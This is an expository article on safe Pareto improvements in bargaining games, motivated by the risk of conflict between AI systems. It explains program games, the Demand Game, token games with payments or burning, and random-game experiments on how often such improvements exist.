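# When is a safe Pareto improvement in each agent's own interest? Obstacles and formal results

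## What a safe Pareto improvement guarantees, and what it does not

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started from. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for players who have representatives play a game for them and cannot assign probabilities to how those representatives will play. Much of the later work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, where researchers want to prevent destructive conflict between advanced AI systems. They worry that systems able to commit credibly to demands may commit to incompatible ones.

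An SPI can reduce the harm when such demands clash, even if agents still make them. It guarantees that no agent ends up worse off, but it doesn't follow that every sensible agent will take part. The guarantee covers all the agents together and compares outcomes with and without the change. But an agent deciding whether to take part controls only its own strategy, and it must choose before it knows what the others will do.

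### The Scheduling Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses an example called the Scheduling Game. Two people want to meet, and each leaves the choice of time to an AI assistant. There are three possible slots, and they meet only if both assistants pick the same one. Player 1 likes slot 1 best, player 2 likes slot 2 best, and both prefer meeting in slot 3 to not meeting.

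| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff, a measure of how much player 1 values the outcome, and the second is player 2's. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if no player gets less from it, and a strict one if some player also gets more. An outcome is efficient if no strict Pareto improvement on it exists. Only the meetings at slot 1 and slot 2 are efficient. Slot 3 is inefficient, though it looks like the natural compromise, because moving to slot 1 gives player 1 two more units and leaves player 2's payoff unchanged, and moving to slot 2 does the same with the roles swapped. Both players still get more from slot 3 than from a missed meeting, which makes it useful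 later on.

A game in which players rank the efficient outcomes differently is a bargaining problem. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), applies the term "bargaining" to litigation, algorithmic trading, diplomacy, and any other dispute over resources in which each side reports what it demands and what it will do if the talks fail. In the Scheduling Game, the talks fail when player 1 holds out for slot 1 and player 2 for slot 2. Each is aiming at an efficient outcome, but together they get (0, 0), the worst possible result.

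### Players who can read each other's code

An AI assistant is software, so other software can in principle inspect it. The program game, a model that goes back to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, assumes that this inspection is complete. Two players simultaneously submit programs, and each program receives the other's source code as input and returns an action in the underlying game, here a slot. p₁ and p₂ denote the two programs, p denotes the pair, and Uᵢ(p) denotes player i's payoff from the actions the programs return. The model assumes that every program halts with an answer, whichever program it receives as input.

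A program of this kind is a conditional commitment that fixes what a player will do based on what the other has committed to. Such commitments can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would gain if both cooperated. *Individually Incentivized Safe Pareto Improvements in Open-Source Bargaining* (Macé et al., 2024) gives a version in which each player's payoff is 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. If both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program's code is identical to mine, otherwise defect", both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program.

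Checking whether the other program is a copy of one's own works less well in a bargaining problem. Both players could submit a program that picks slot 1 when it meets its own copy, or both could submit one that picks slot 2. Either would work, but player 1 prefers the first program and player 2 the second, and they can't determine which to settle on by reading code.

To study what happens when players fail to settle, DiGiovanni and colleagues drop the usual assumption of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best against the strategies the others actually use. They require only a subjective equilibrium, a concept from the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Player i has a probability distribution βᵢ over the programs its counterpart (the other player) might submit, and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff under βᵢ. These beliefs need not be accurate. The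 condition is so weak that it would be almost useless for predicting what players do, since a great many pairs of programs satisfy it for some beliefs. The paper instead uses it to prove that players prefer certain programs under any beliefs that meet stated assumptions. Such a result is stronger than one that first assumes the players have guessed each other correctly.

The paper's example of failure uses two programs for each player. One makes an unconditional demand, which for player 1 is "always slot 1". The other, called the conceding program here, yields only to an unconditional demand. Player 2's version returns slot 1 if player 1's code is exactly "always slot 1", and otherwise returns slot 2. It is reasonable to expect a counterpart to use this program, because it gets player 2 the meeting it prefers against anyone who will yield and avoids a clash with anyone who plainly will not.

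Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will submit the conceding program with probability q and "always slot 2" with probability 1 − q. Submitting "always slot 1" earns player 1 3 against the conceding program and 0 against the unconditional one, for an average of 3q. If player 1 submits any other program, player 2's program chooses slot 2 in both cases, so player 1 earns at most 1. Player 1 therefore does best with "always slot 1" if q exceeds one third. Player 2, reasoning in the same way about player 1, does best with "always slot 2". Both submit their unconditional programs, and the meeting does not take place. Each program is a best response to its player's beliefs, though those beliefs were wrong, so the pair is a subjective equilibrium with payoffs (0, 0).

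Macé and colleagues give an example with the same structure but higher stakes. Two countries dispute a territory worth 100 units, and a war would do 50 units of damage to each. Each expects the other to back down only if faced with an all-or-nothing ultimatum, so both issue one and they fight.

### Why transparency does not prevent the clash

The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fight: they cannot commit to a settlement, they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) applies these reasons to AI systems. None of them explains the missed meeting, because the programs are binding, both players know all the payoffs, and the players could draw lots between slot 1 and slot 2 even though they cannot split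 a slot.

The example might still seem to depend on the players choosing simultaneously, or on considering too few programs. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) addresses this concern by going through the ways an agent might try to make its demands fit its counterpart's. The post considers two bargainers in general, but the reasoning also applies to the Scheduling Game.

Player 2 could avoid the risk of a clash by looking at player 1's program before choosing. But player 1 can foresee this and add a clause to its program that raises its demand if player 2 looked first, since a counterpart who looks probably intends to adapt. In the Scheduling Game, such a clause would hold player 2 to slot 1, which is worth 1 to player 2. Committing to slot 2 without looking is worth 3 to player 2 if player 1 gives way and 0 if it does not. So a player 2 who cares about the average payoff will prefer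 not to look if it thinks the chance that player 1 will give way is above one third. Even if player 1 could not write the clause into its program, it could watch for player 2 to look and then lock in a high demand.

Alternatively, player 2 could commit blind to a program that asks for slot 2 but falls back to slot 1 if it finds that the two demands would clash. The conceding program works roughly this way, and "always slot 1" takes advantage of it. A counterpart who expects programs to back down when they find a clash has a reason to demand more. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), describes the same difficulty with two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, where each needs time to verify what the other has done. Either system could promise to revoke its demand if it finds an incompatible one, but each may decline to because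 the promise invites the other to demand more.

If two very capable agents reasoned alike, each could treat its own choice as settling, or at least predicting, the other's, so a decision to make a moderate demand would in effect be a decision for both. DiGiovanni replies that this takes much more than a shared theory of rational choice. Two agents who accept the same theory may still model the situation differently, focus on different evidence about each other, approximate the same ideal calculation in different ways, or know different things when they commit.

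The argument shows that being able to commit and to read the other side's commitments does not remove the incentive to commit without reading. DiGiovanni says explicitly that clashes need not be inevitable and that risking them need not be rational. A player 2 who is cautious, or who thinks player 1 is stubborn, will read player 1's commitment first and settle for slot 1.

That incentive is also DiGiovanni's main reason for distrusting equilibrium as a starting point. Predicting a Nash equilibrium assumes that each agent has somehow formed correct expectations about the other's strategy. In these bargaining problems, an agent may have good reason not to form them, since learning enough to coordinate can lead it to coordinate on the outcome it likes less. DiGiovanni instead recommends, with support from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, treating other agents' choices as one more uncertain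 fact about the world, asking what an agent could plausibly believe about them, and working out what it would do given those beliefs.

The post considers several defences of equilibrium. One is that rational agents learn from each other's past behaviour, and that some theorems show such learning leads to equilibrium, including a well-known result by Kalai and Lehrer, who also supplied the notion of subjective equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that the past behaviour comes from other occasions, often with lower stakes, when the counterpart held beliefs it has since revised. It is unclear how to extrapolate from those occasions to the current bargain, and reasonable agents might do so differently. Another defence is that a rational agent can predict other rational agents by introspection. This would work within a cluster of closely similar agents, but there may be many such clusters, none of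 them obviously irrational. In response to the claim that real agents do play equilibria, DiGiovanni points out that people often depart from them even in games with few strategies.

This last reply is the weakest of the three, because human mistakes in simple games are weak evidence of how much more capable agents would act in complicated ones. But the case for dropping the equilibrium assumption does not depend on it. If agents might hold any of several reasonable beliefs, a result that assumes they have guessed correctly leaves out the situations in which bargaining fails. Without the equilibrium assumption, however, the results about SPIs depend on assumptions about beliefs, and are only as good as those assumptions.

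### The definition

If one cannot count on agents to avoid incompatible demands, one can try to make the incompatibility cheaper. DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI for program games as follows. Let f be a transformation that takes each player's program and returns a new one, so that the pair p = (p₁, p₂) becomes f(p) = (f₁(p₁), f₂(p₂)). Then f is an SPI if

Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every player i and every pair of programs p,

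and if, for at least one pair p, some player does strictly better.

The improvement is safe because it holds for every pair of programs. In the Scheduling Game, having both players always pick slot 3 helps them if they would have clashed, but player 1 loses two units if they would have met at slot 1. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 gives each player 2 on average, twice what slot 3 gives, but it is also unsafe, because player 1 would have got 3 in the cases where player 2 was going to concede. A third rule keeps whatever the original programs would have produced if the slots match, and moves both players to slot 3 if they do not. This rule is an SPI, because it turns (0, 0) into (1, 1) and leaves every other result alone, so neither player loses under any pair of original programs. The coin would have been better for players who were certain to clash, but the SPI works without anyone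 having to know, or agree on, what the players would have done.

A transformation also does not require the players to share an idea of fairness. It takes their demands as given, so an SPI is compatible with any view of who deserves what. In the agenda, DiGiovanni counts this as a main advantage over the classic bargaining solutions of John Nash and others, each of which selects one division as right and helps only agents who accept it. The scope of the guarantee depends on which programs the definition covers. In the broadest version, p can be any pair of conditional commitments. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original definition covers only the ways representatives might play a given game.

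The standard example outside the Scheduling Game is simulated conflict, which Clifton illustrates with a case from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth d to each of them. If they fight, the first wins with probability p (here a number, not a program), and fighting costs each side c, so their expected payoffs are pd − c and (1 − p)d − c. Suppose that both trust the same war simulator and so agree on p. If they instead give the territory to whichever side wins one run of the simulator, each saves the cost of fighting, and their expected payoffs become pd and (1 − p)d. With a territory worth 100, a 60% chance for the first country and a cost of 20 each, war gives them 40 and 20, while the simulated war gives them 60 and 40. The country that loses the simulation might have won the real war, so the improvement is in expected payoffs.

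For this to be an SPI, the countries must do more than replace a real war with a simulated one. In the version the agenda describes, they also commit to bargain just as they would if failure meant a real war. A country that would have given in still does so on the same terms, and if bargaining fails, they use the less destructive simulation instead of fighting. The balance of power between them stays the same, so neither side becomes easier to exploit and conflicts become no more frequent. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent, but warns that it differs in important respects.

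The promise to bargain as before matters because a country that would have yielded to avoid a ruinous war has much less reason to yield to avoid a simulated one. The definition compares f(p) with p for the same p, so it does not guarantee that agents who know f is available would still choose the p they would have chosen without it.

### From the joint guarantee to the individual choice

The guarantee holds ex post, meaning that for any fixed programs, the players do at least as well with the transformation as without it. But each player decides ex ante, before it knows its counterpart's program, based on its own beliefs. In the agenda, DiGiovanni asks when agents prefer ex ante to implement an SPI that is better for everyone ex post relative to any original strategies, and when they would rather keep their original strategies.

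It is tempting to put the whole difficulty down to uncertainty, but uncertainty alone would do no harm. Imagine one switch that applies f to both programs at once and changes nothing else. Since the inequality holds for every p, it also holds on average over any probability distribution on p. Each player would be willing to throw the switch, however uncertain or mistaken its beliefs were. The trouble is that there is no such switch. Player 1 can turn p₁ into f₁(p₁) and has no power over what player 2 submits. It must therefore ask whether

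the expected value of U₁(f₁(p₁), p₂) is at least the expected value of U₁(p₁, p₂),

where both averages run over the programs p₂ that player 1 thinks its counterpart may submit. Some of these will carry out the SPI and some will not. The definition of an SPI constrains the case in which both players transform their programs. It places no condition on what happens when only one does.

A version of the Scheduling Game shows how much can go wrong there. Suppose the original programs are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", which clashed before. When two transformed programs meet, they follow the rule given above: they keep a match and turn a clash into a meeting at slot 3. When a transformed program meets an untransformed one, the transformed program picks its counterpart's favourite slot. This transformation satisfies the definition of an SPI. An agent participates by submitting the transformed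 program and opts out by submitting the original.

| | Player 2 participates | Player 2 opts out |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 participates | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 opts out | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The SPI guarantee is that both players do better in the top left cell than in the bottom right one. Player 1, however, chooses between the upper and lower rows, while player 2 chooses the column. Player 1 gets 1 by participating, whatever player 2 does. By opting out, player 1 gets 3 if player 2 participates and 0 if player 2 opts out. If player 1 assigns probability r to player 2's participating, opting out yields 3r on average, so player 1 opts out when r is above one third. If each player assigns a probability of more than one third to the other's participating, both opt out and the outcome is (0, 0) again. The conflict over which slot to choose therefore recurs in the choice of whether to participate,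 with the same threshold.

Nobody would recommend an SPI of this design. The problem comes from the two cells where a participant meets a refuser, and a better transformation would fill them differently. If a transformed program kept its original demand against an untransformed one, both cells would be (0, 0), and neither player could gain by staying out. Renegotiation programs, which DiGiovanni and colleagues use to build their SPIs, work this way. Even so, the table depends on three assumptions that a real agent would have to assess: that its counterpart's demands are the same in both rows, that the original programs are the only alternative to joining, and that there is only one SPI to join.

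Each of these can fail, and agents may have other reasons to refuse. Agents may disagree about what would happen without the SPI, and so about what it improves on. Some other strategy may beat both the default (what an agent would have done anyway) and its transformed version. Counterparts may bargain harder once conflict does less damage. The agenda separates counterparts who do this while participating from those who do it after opting out, because a remedy for one may not work for the other. Joining or refusing may also reveal something about how an agent bargains. A 2026 post summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists signalling aggressiveness as one of three obstacles, along with higher demands and the choice between SPIs. That choice is an obstacle because agents who all want some SPI may rank the candidates differently, and if they insist on different ones,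 they face the same bargaining problem they began with.

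## Disagreement about what would happen otherwise

To agree that a bargain improves on the default, agents need some idea of what would happen by default, and their ideas may differ. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can Dare (keep going) or Swerve.

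| | Player 2: Dare | Player 2: Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1: Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The players could toss a coin to decide who Dares and who Swerves, which would give each of them 3 on average. A player who thinks a crash is likely will accept. But suppose each player expects to Dare while the other Swerves, and so expects 5 from playing the game as it stands. At least one of them must be wrong, but each may think it is the other. No outcome in the table gives the two players more than 6 in total, so no agreement can give both of them the 5 they expect.

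Asking the players what they expect and looking for a middle ground between their answers would not help much, because each player gains by sounding more confident than it is. A player who says it is sure to win is also telling its counterpart that it intends to Dare and that the counterpart had better Swerve. The same difficulty limits the "folk theorems" about commitment, which show that players who can bind themselves can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. But to settle on particular payoffs, the players may first have to agree on how they would otherwise have played.

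### Changing the game and leaving the outcome open

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by changing the game without settling its result in advance. In their main example, the Demand Game, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia want the same oil-rich desert, and each country's parliament (the principal) leaves the decision to a commission (its representative). A parliament trusts its commission's judgment more than its own, so by default it would tell the commission to do whatever is best for the country. It assigns no probabilities to what the two commissions will then do, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It will therefore accept a change to the game only if, under some weak assumptions, the change cannot leave it worse off however the commissions play.

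Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do so with its military (DM, RM) or with only its leader (DL, RL). Oesterheld and Conitzer give the following payoffs, with Aliceland's first in each cell.

| | Bobbesia: DM | Bobbesia: RM | Bobbesia: DL | Bobbesia: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland: DM | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland: RM | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland: DL | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
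| Aliceland: RL | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries send their armies to claim the desert, they fight a devastating war. A country that raises no army is open to invasion by one that does, so each military action strictly dominates each unarmed one, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other country does. For instance, if Aliceland plays DM rather than DL, it gets −3 instead of −5, 2 instead of −5, 5 instead of 1 or 5 instead of 2, depending on the other country's action.

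The argument rests on two assumptions about the commissions:

- They never play a strictly dominated action, and deleting such an action from the game does not change how they play the rest.
- Once no dominated actions remain, they play isomorphic games alike. Two games are isomorphic if one can pair up their actions so that each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of its payoffs in the other, plus a constant. Like a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, this changes the numbers and leaves every preference as it was, including preferences between gambles.

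By the first assumption, the commissions will play the Demand Game as if it consisted only of DM and RM. Suppose the parliaments jointly tell them to choose only between DL and RL, and to treat (DL, DL) as worth −3 to each side. A parliament could make its commission do so by paying it on that scale. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, with DL in place of DM and RL in place of RM, so by the second assumption they play the new game as they would have played the old one. If Aliceland's commission would have taken the desert unopposed, it still does. If both would have sent armies, both now send only their leaders, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. The other three outcomes have the same payoffs as before.

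The scheme fails without the false payoff. If the commissions knew that a clash between leaders was harmless, DL would strictly dominate RL, both would always demand, and each country would get 1. A country whose commission would have won the desert would then get 1 instead of 2. The parliaments avoid this by making their commissions fear a clash as much as they would fear war.

One could object that the parliaments can reasonably predict how the commissions will play. The game is symmetric and has one symmetric equilibrium, in which each commission plays DM with probability 1/4. War would then occur with probability 1/16, and each country's expected payoff would be 0.75, which the SPI raises to 1. Parliaments that trusted this prediction could instead agree on (RM, RM) and get 1 each for certain. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity, and that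 in many games it is unclear which equilibrium to expect. The SPI is useful to parliaments that reject the prediction or accept different ones.

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalise the example using outcome correspondences, which are claims of the form "if the representatives would reach this outcome in one game, they would reach one of those outcomes in the other". They prove that a new game is an SPI on the original exactly when some true correspondence maps each outcome of the original game only to outcomes of the new game that are at least as good for every player.

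That search can be hard. Deleting the dominated actions takes little time, but one must then map the reduced game into the full one so that each outcome corresponds to one at least as good for every player. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such a mapping exists is NP-complete, even with two players, by showing that a method for doing so could also be used to find a copy of one network inside another. A computer can check a proposed SPI quickly, but unless P = NP, no method finds one quickly in every game. The search is manageable when few actions survive the deletion, because it takes time of order mˡ, where m is the number of actions in the full game and l is the number in the reduced one.

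Sometimes one player can bring about an SPI alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource. The first always does better by stealing it, and the second responds by guarding it, which harms both players. If player 1 binds its robot not to steal, player 2's robot can stop guarding. Player 1 must also adjust its robot's payoffs so that the remaining choice between two projects keeps its old structure. A player with this power might prefer to commit to whatever suits it best, ignoring the other's interests. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other player may retaliate against a commitment that forces an unfair result on it, and that a reputation for resisting coercion is useful.

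Insisting on safety can also rule out changes that would raise both players' average payoffs. In one example, a game like Chicken, the representatives end up at (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, so each player averages 2. Each would get 3 if both used a third action, but dominance eliminates that action. No SPI achieves an average of 3 for each player, because a safe change has to preserve (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are both efficient. Principals who shared a reliable forecast of these odds would do better to act on it than to insist on safety.

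### Promises that others can check afterwards

The Demand Game scheme works only if each country can verify that the other's commission pursues the altered payoffs. This may be feasible with software, but is much less feasible when people decide in their own heads. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study commitments that are ex post verifiable, meaning that anyone who watches the game can tell afterwards whether a player broke its promise. Courts or the threat of a damaged reputation can enforce such promises.

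The simplest commitment is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. It would not be enough in the Demand Game, because two countries that only gave up their armies would both demand the desert every time. Deciding whether a game has any disarmament that is an SPI is also NP-complete.

A more flexible device is the token game. Each player writes a move on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over at the same time. The moves have no effect in themselves, but the players have promised what they will do in the real game for each pair of moves. The promise may involve a lottery, run with public coin flips or a cryptographic equivalent. If the resulting payoffs make the token game isomorphic to the original, with every outcome at least as good for everyone and some strictly better, it is an SPI under the same two assumptions. Nobody has to change anyone's goals, and the players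 can play the token game themselves.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* uses the example of two countries disputing a newly ice-free seaway. By default, each claims the disputed part either by sending its navy or by announcement. If both send navies, each gets −10, and if both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The countries could also claim the whole seaway. Dominance rules this out, but if both did so and only one sent its navy, they would get 8 and −1. A lottery between the two versions of that outcome, with two-to-one odds in favor of the country that would have got 5, yields expected payoffs of 5 and 2 instead of 5 and 0. The token game changes every payoff v to 0.6v + 2. The paper prints −5.5 for the clash of navies, but the formula gives −4, which the countries can reach with an even lottery between both fighting and both announcing.

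In two-player games, isomorphic token games of this kind cannot help if the default can lead to two efficient outcomes with different payoffs. An SPI must leave the payoffs of both outcomes unchanged. An isomorphism applies an affine function to each player's payoffs, and an affine function that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged. This rules out such improvements in ordinary Chicken and in the Scheduling Game, where meeting at slot 1 and meeting at slot 2 are both efficient. It would rule them out in the Demand Game too, but the scheme there can improve one outcome and leave the other three unchanged because the commissions still treat the improved outcome as war.

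### Chicken with Concede

*Expanding and Evaluating* considers Chicken with Concede, a game in which player 2 has a third action, Concede. If player 2 concedes, player 1 gets a payoff of 8 and player 2 gets 0, regardless of what player 1 does.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 never plays Concede by default, because Concede gives it 0 and Swerve gives it 1 or 3. But Concede produces 8 units in total, more than any other outcome, and here the players can promise to pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use these two facts to build a token game that turns every default payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5.

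| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays it 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays it 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays it 4 |
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both Dare with probability 5/12, both Swerve with probability 7/12 |

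The first three rows divide the 8 units in different ways. In the last row, 5/12 of −9 plus 7/12 of 3 is −2. Token payoffs are never lower than the default ones, and since both players' payoffs follow the same formula, the token game is isomorphic to Chicken. Each player still has a reason to Dare if they expect the other to Swerve, and they still do badly if both Dare.

Each player gains half the difference between its default payoff and 5. A player certain of winning therefore expects 5 either way, and a player with any doubt about winning expects to gain. Suppose each is 95% sure that it can Dare and win, and assigns the remaining 5% to a crash. Each then expects 4.3 from the default. No fixed division could satisfy both, because together they would want 8.6 and at most 8 is available. Both would accept the token game, from which each expects 4.65. Those expectations total 9.3, so the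 players are still too optimistic taken together, but they do not need to resolve that disagreement to accept the game. They also gain nothing by exaggerating their confidence when negotiating, because the token payoffs do not depend on the beliefs they report.

### Burning, paying and betting

The paper adds three kinds of promise to the basic token game and works out when each makes an SPI possible.

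The strangest promise is to burn utility, that is, to destroy some of one's own payoff. Chicken with Concede shows how this can help create a Pareto improvement when the players cannot pay each other. The outcome (1, 5) is then efficient and has to stay fixed. Player 1's payoffs cannot change at all, because it can get both more and less than 1 by default, and any linear change that keeps 1 fixed would lower its payoffs either above or below 1. Player 2's payoffs below 5 can rise, because 5 is its highest. To make a crash less bad for player 2, the players could promise that when both Dare they will play (1, 5) a quarter of the time. This raises player 2's payoff from −9 to −5.5, but it also raises player 1's from −9 to −6.5, which would make player 1 more willing to Dare. If player 1 burns the extra 2.5, its incentives stay as they were.

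In general, for two players, an SPI with burning exists if no outcome that survives the deletion of dominated actions is efficient in the full game. It also exists if exactly one efficient pair of payoffs survives, that pair gives some player their highest surviving payoff, and that player has at least one other surviving payoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also prove that where a plain token game cannot produce an SPI, burning can produce one that benefits only one player.

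Payments are more powerful. The model assumes players can transfer any amount without loss, so the only limit is the highest total payoff in the game. If no surviving outcome reaches that total, an SPI exists, because the players can raise everyone's payoff a little in every surviving outcome. If some surviving outcomes do reach it, an SPI still exists as long as one player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest among all surviving outcomes, and the player gets a different payoff in at least one other surviving outcome.

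Payments can therefore help even when no action is dominated. Suppose player 1's prize for winning ordinary Chicken rises from 5 to 6, so that (6, 1) becomes the only outcome with the highest total, 7. A token game can then change each of player 1's payoffs v to 0.8v + 1.2 and leave player 2's unchanged. When player 2 would have won, player 2 instead lets player 1 win and collects a payment of 4, so the payoffs are (2, 5) instead of (1, 5). This doesn't work in ordinary Chicken because every outcome except the crash already totals 6, and each player gets a different amount in each of those outcomes.

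For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add an outside buyer. The players agree that they will never really crash. They play the token game, choose a real outcome worth 6 in total, and then make transfers so that each ends with the payoff the token outcome would have given it. After a token crash those payoffs total −18, so 24 units are left over. The players sell the buyer the right to this surplus in advance and split the price. If each Dares with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, a token crash has probability 1/36 and the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. If the buyer pays that much, the players' expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the maximum.

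Under mild conditions on the buyer's beliefs, the method fails only if every surviving outcome has the same total and no deleted outcome has a higher one. It requires that the players commit to nothing else before the sale, that they learn nothing about each other from the price (which they can keep sealed in escrow), and that the buyer cannot influence how they play. The last condition is important because the buyer profits when the players clash. The players can be certain of the improvement without estimating the probability of a clash, because they sell the uncertain part to the buyer, who does need an estimate.

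### How often these improvements exist

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, 350,000 in all. They drew each payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game, they checked whether an SPI exists and calculated how much the best one adds to the players' total payoff if all surviving outcomes are equally likely.

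| Method | Games with an SPI | Mean gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| One fixed agreement, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Altered goals for representatives | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Altered goals, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game, with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

Without payments, the more elaborate methods do barely better than a single fixed agreement that beats every default outcome, and altering the representatives' goals does slightly worse. Token games with payments do far better than the other methods, but much of their advantage comes from SPIs that help only one player. Only one player can gain in 33% of all games, or 71% of the games where the method works. Both players can gain in another 13% of all games. A one-sided SPI meets the definition, but the player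 who gets nothing from it has no reason to sign and would refuse if signing made it any worse off.

The percentages also depend on the kind of game. Independent random payoffs seldom produce bargaining problems, in which the players' interests conflict over several efficient outcomes, and token games without payments have difficulty with these problems. Larger games have fewer dominated actions to exploit, which is one reason the experiments stopped at 9×9. The results compare methods fairly on the same games, but they are a poor guide to how often two countries or two AI systems in a real dispute would find an SPI.

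### Would the players play both games alike?

Each proof shows that one game is safely better than another if players treat certain games alike. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies this kind of inference for any assumptions about how games correspond. It represents the games and assumptions as a binary constraint structure, in which each game is a variable whose value is its unknown outcome and each assumption is a constraint linking two variables. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is better in every pattern of play that satisfies all the constraints. Deciding whether this holds is co-NP-complete in general, so again a fast method is unlikely to exist. But if the assumptions are max-closed, as the two above are, a polynomial-time method that repeatedly chains correspondences together finds every safe improvement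 that follows from them. The inference is therefore sound, and the doubts concern the assumption that players treat isomorphic games alike.

There is a good case for the assumption, because isomorphic games have the same equilibria and the same dominated actions, so a player who reasons only from payoffs has no reason to treat them differently. The two assumptions are also consistent with each other. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this by imagining representatives who each own a book with one page for every type of reduced game, and who always play what the relevant page recommends. Such representatives satisfy both assumptions, but this doesn't show that real players do.

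Real players may also respond to more than payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out because of its name or setting. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that if context affects play, it belongs in the description of the game, and the assumption then covers only games whose contexts also correspond. A naval confrontation and an exchange of slips of paper have very different contexts, and someone has to judge whether the difference matters. They also concede that a safer version of Chicken may not preserve the original payoffs. Drivers win admiration by accepting a grave risk, and they may win less of it if everyone knows that they have arranged a safer way to settle the matter.

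In Chicken with Concede, a player who Dares expects 5 − 14p by default if the chance of a crash is p, and 5 − 7q in the token game if the chance there is q. The player gains from the token game as long as q is less than twice p, so the player who saw a 5% chance of a crash gains if q is below 10%. A player who was certain of winning has no margin for error, and expects to lose by agreeing if it suspects even slightly that the token game will make its counterpart bolder. Such players were the reason for looking beyond fixed compromises. The token game frees players from having to agree about how they would play Chicken, but they must still agree, with great confidence, that they would play the token version in the same way. A less harmful crash could well make a counterpart bolder, and whether it would is a separate obstacle to taking part.

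The random-game experiments cannot settle the question because they assume isomorphic play when counting SPIs. Testing that assumption would require people or AI systems to play both a game and its token version.

A stronger form of commitment makes the assumption unnecessary. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and who jointly promise to act on a function of it. They can then keep every efficient default outcome and replace the inefficient ones, so an SPI exists whenever the default might lead to an inefficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, one such rule keeps a match and turns a missed meeting into slot 3. The players choose only once, so they don't have to play a second game like the first. The hard part is proving what one would have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that a player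 could do this by being publicly known to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. A program whose source code others can read could offer similar proof.

### One joint commitment and one default

These results let two players agree to an improvement without sharing a forecast, or even having one. But the comparison is always between a commitment that everyone joins and a single alternative, in which everyone plays the original game as usual. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do not consider token games with a single participant, since promising to act on the result of a token game makes little sense if nobody else plays it.

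Oesterheld and Conitzer consider whether a player might deviate from an SPI. They prove that every SPI is the result of some Nash equilibrium of a program game, as long as the default gives each player, on average, at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In this equilibrium, each principal submits a program that carries out the SPI if all the programs match and otherwise punishes whoever submitted a different one. In the Demand Game, the punishment is to play DM, and a lone defector can do no better than reply with RM and get 0.

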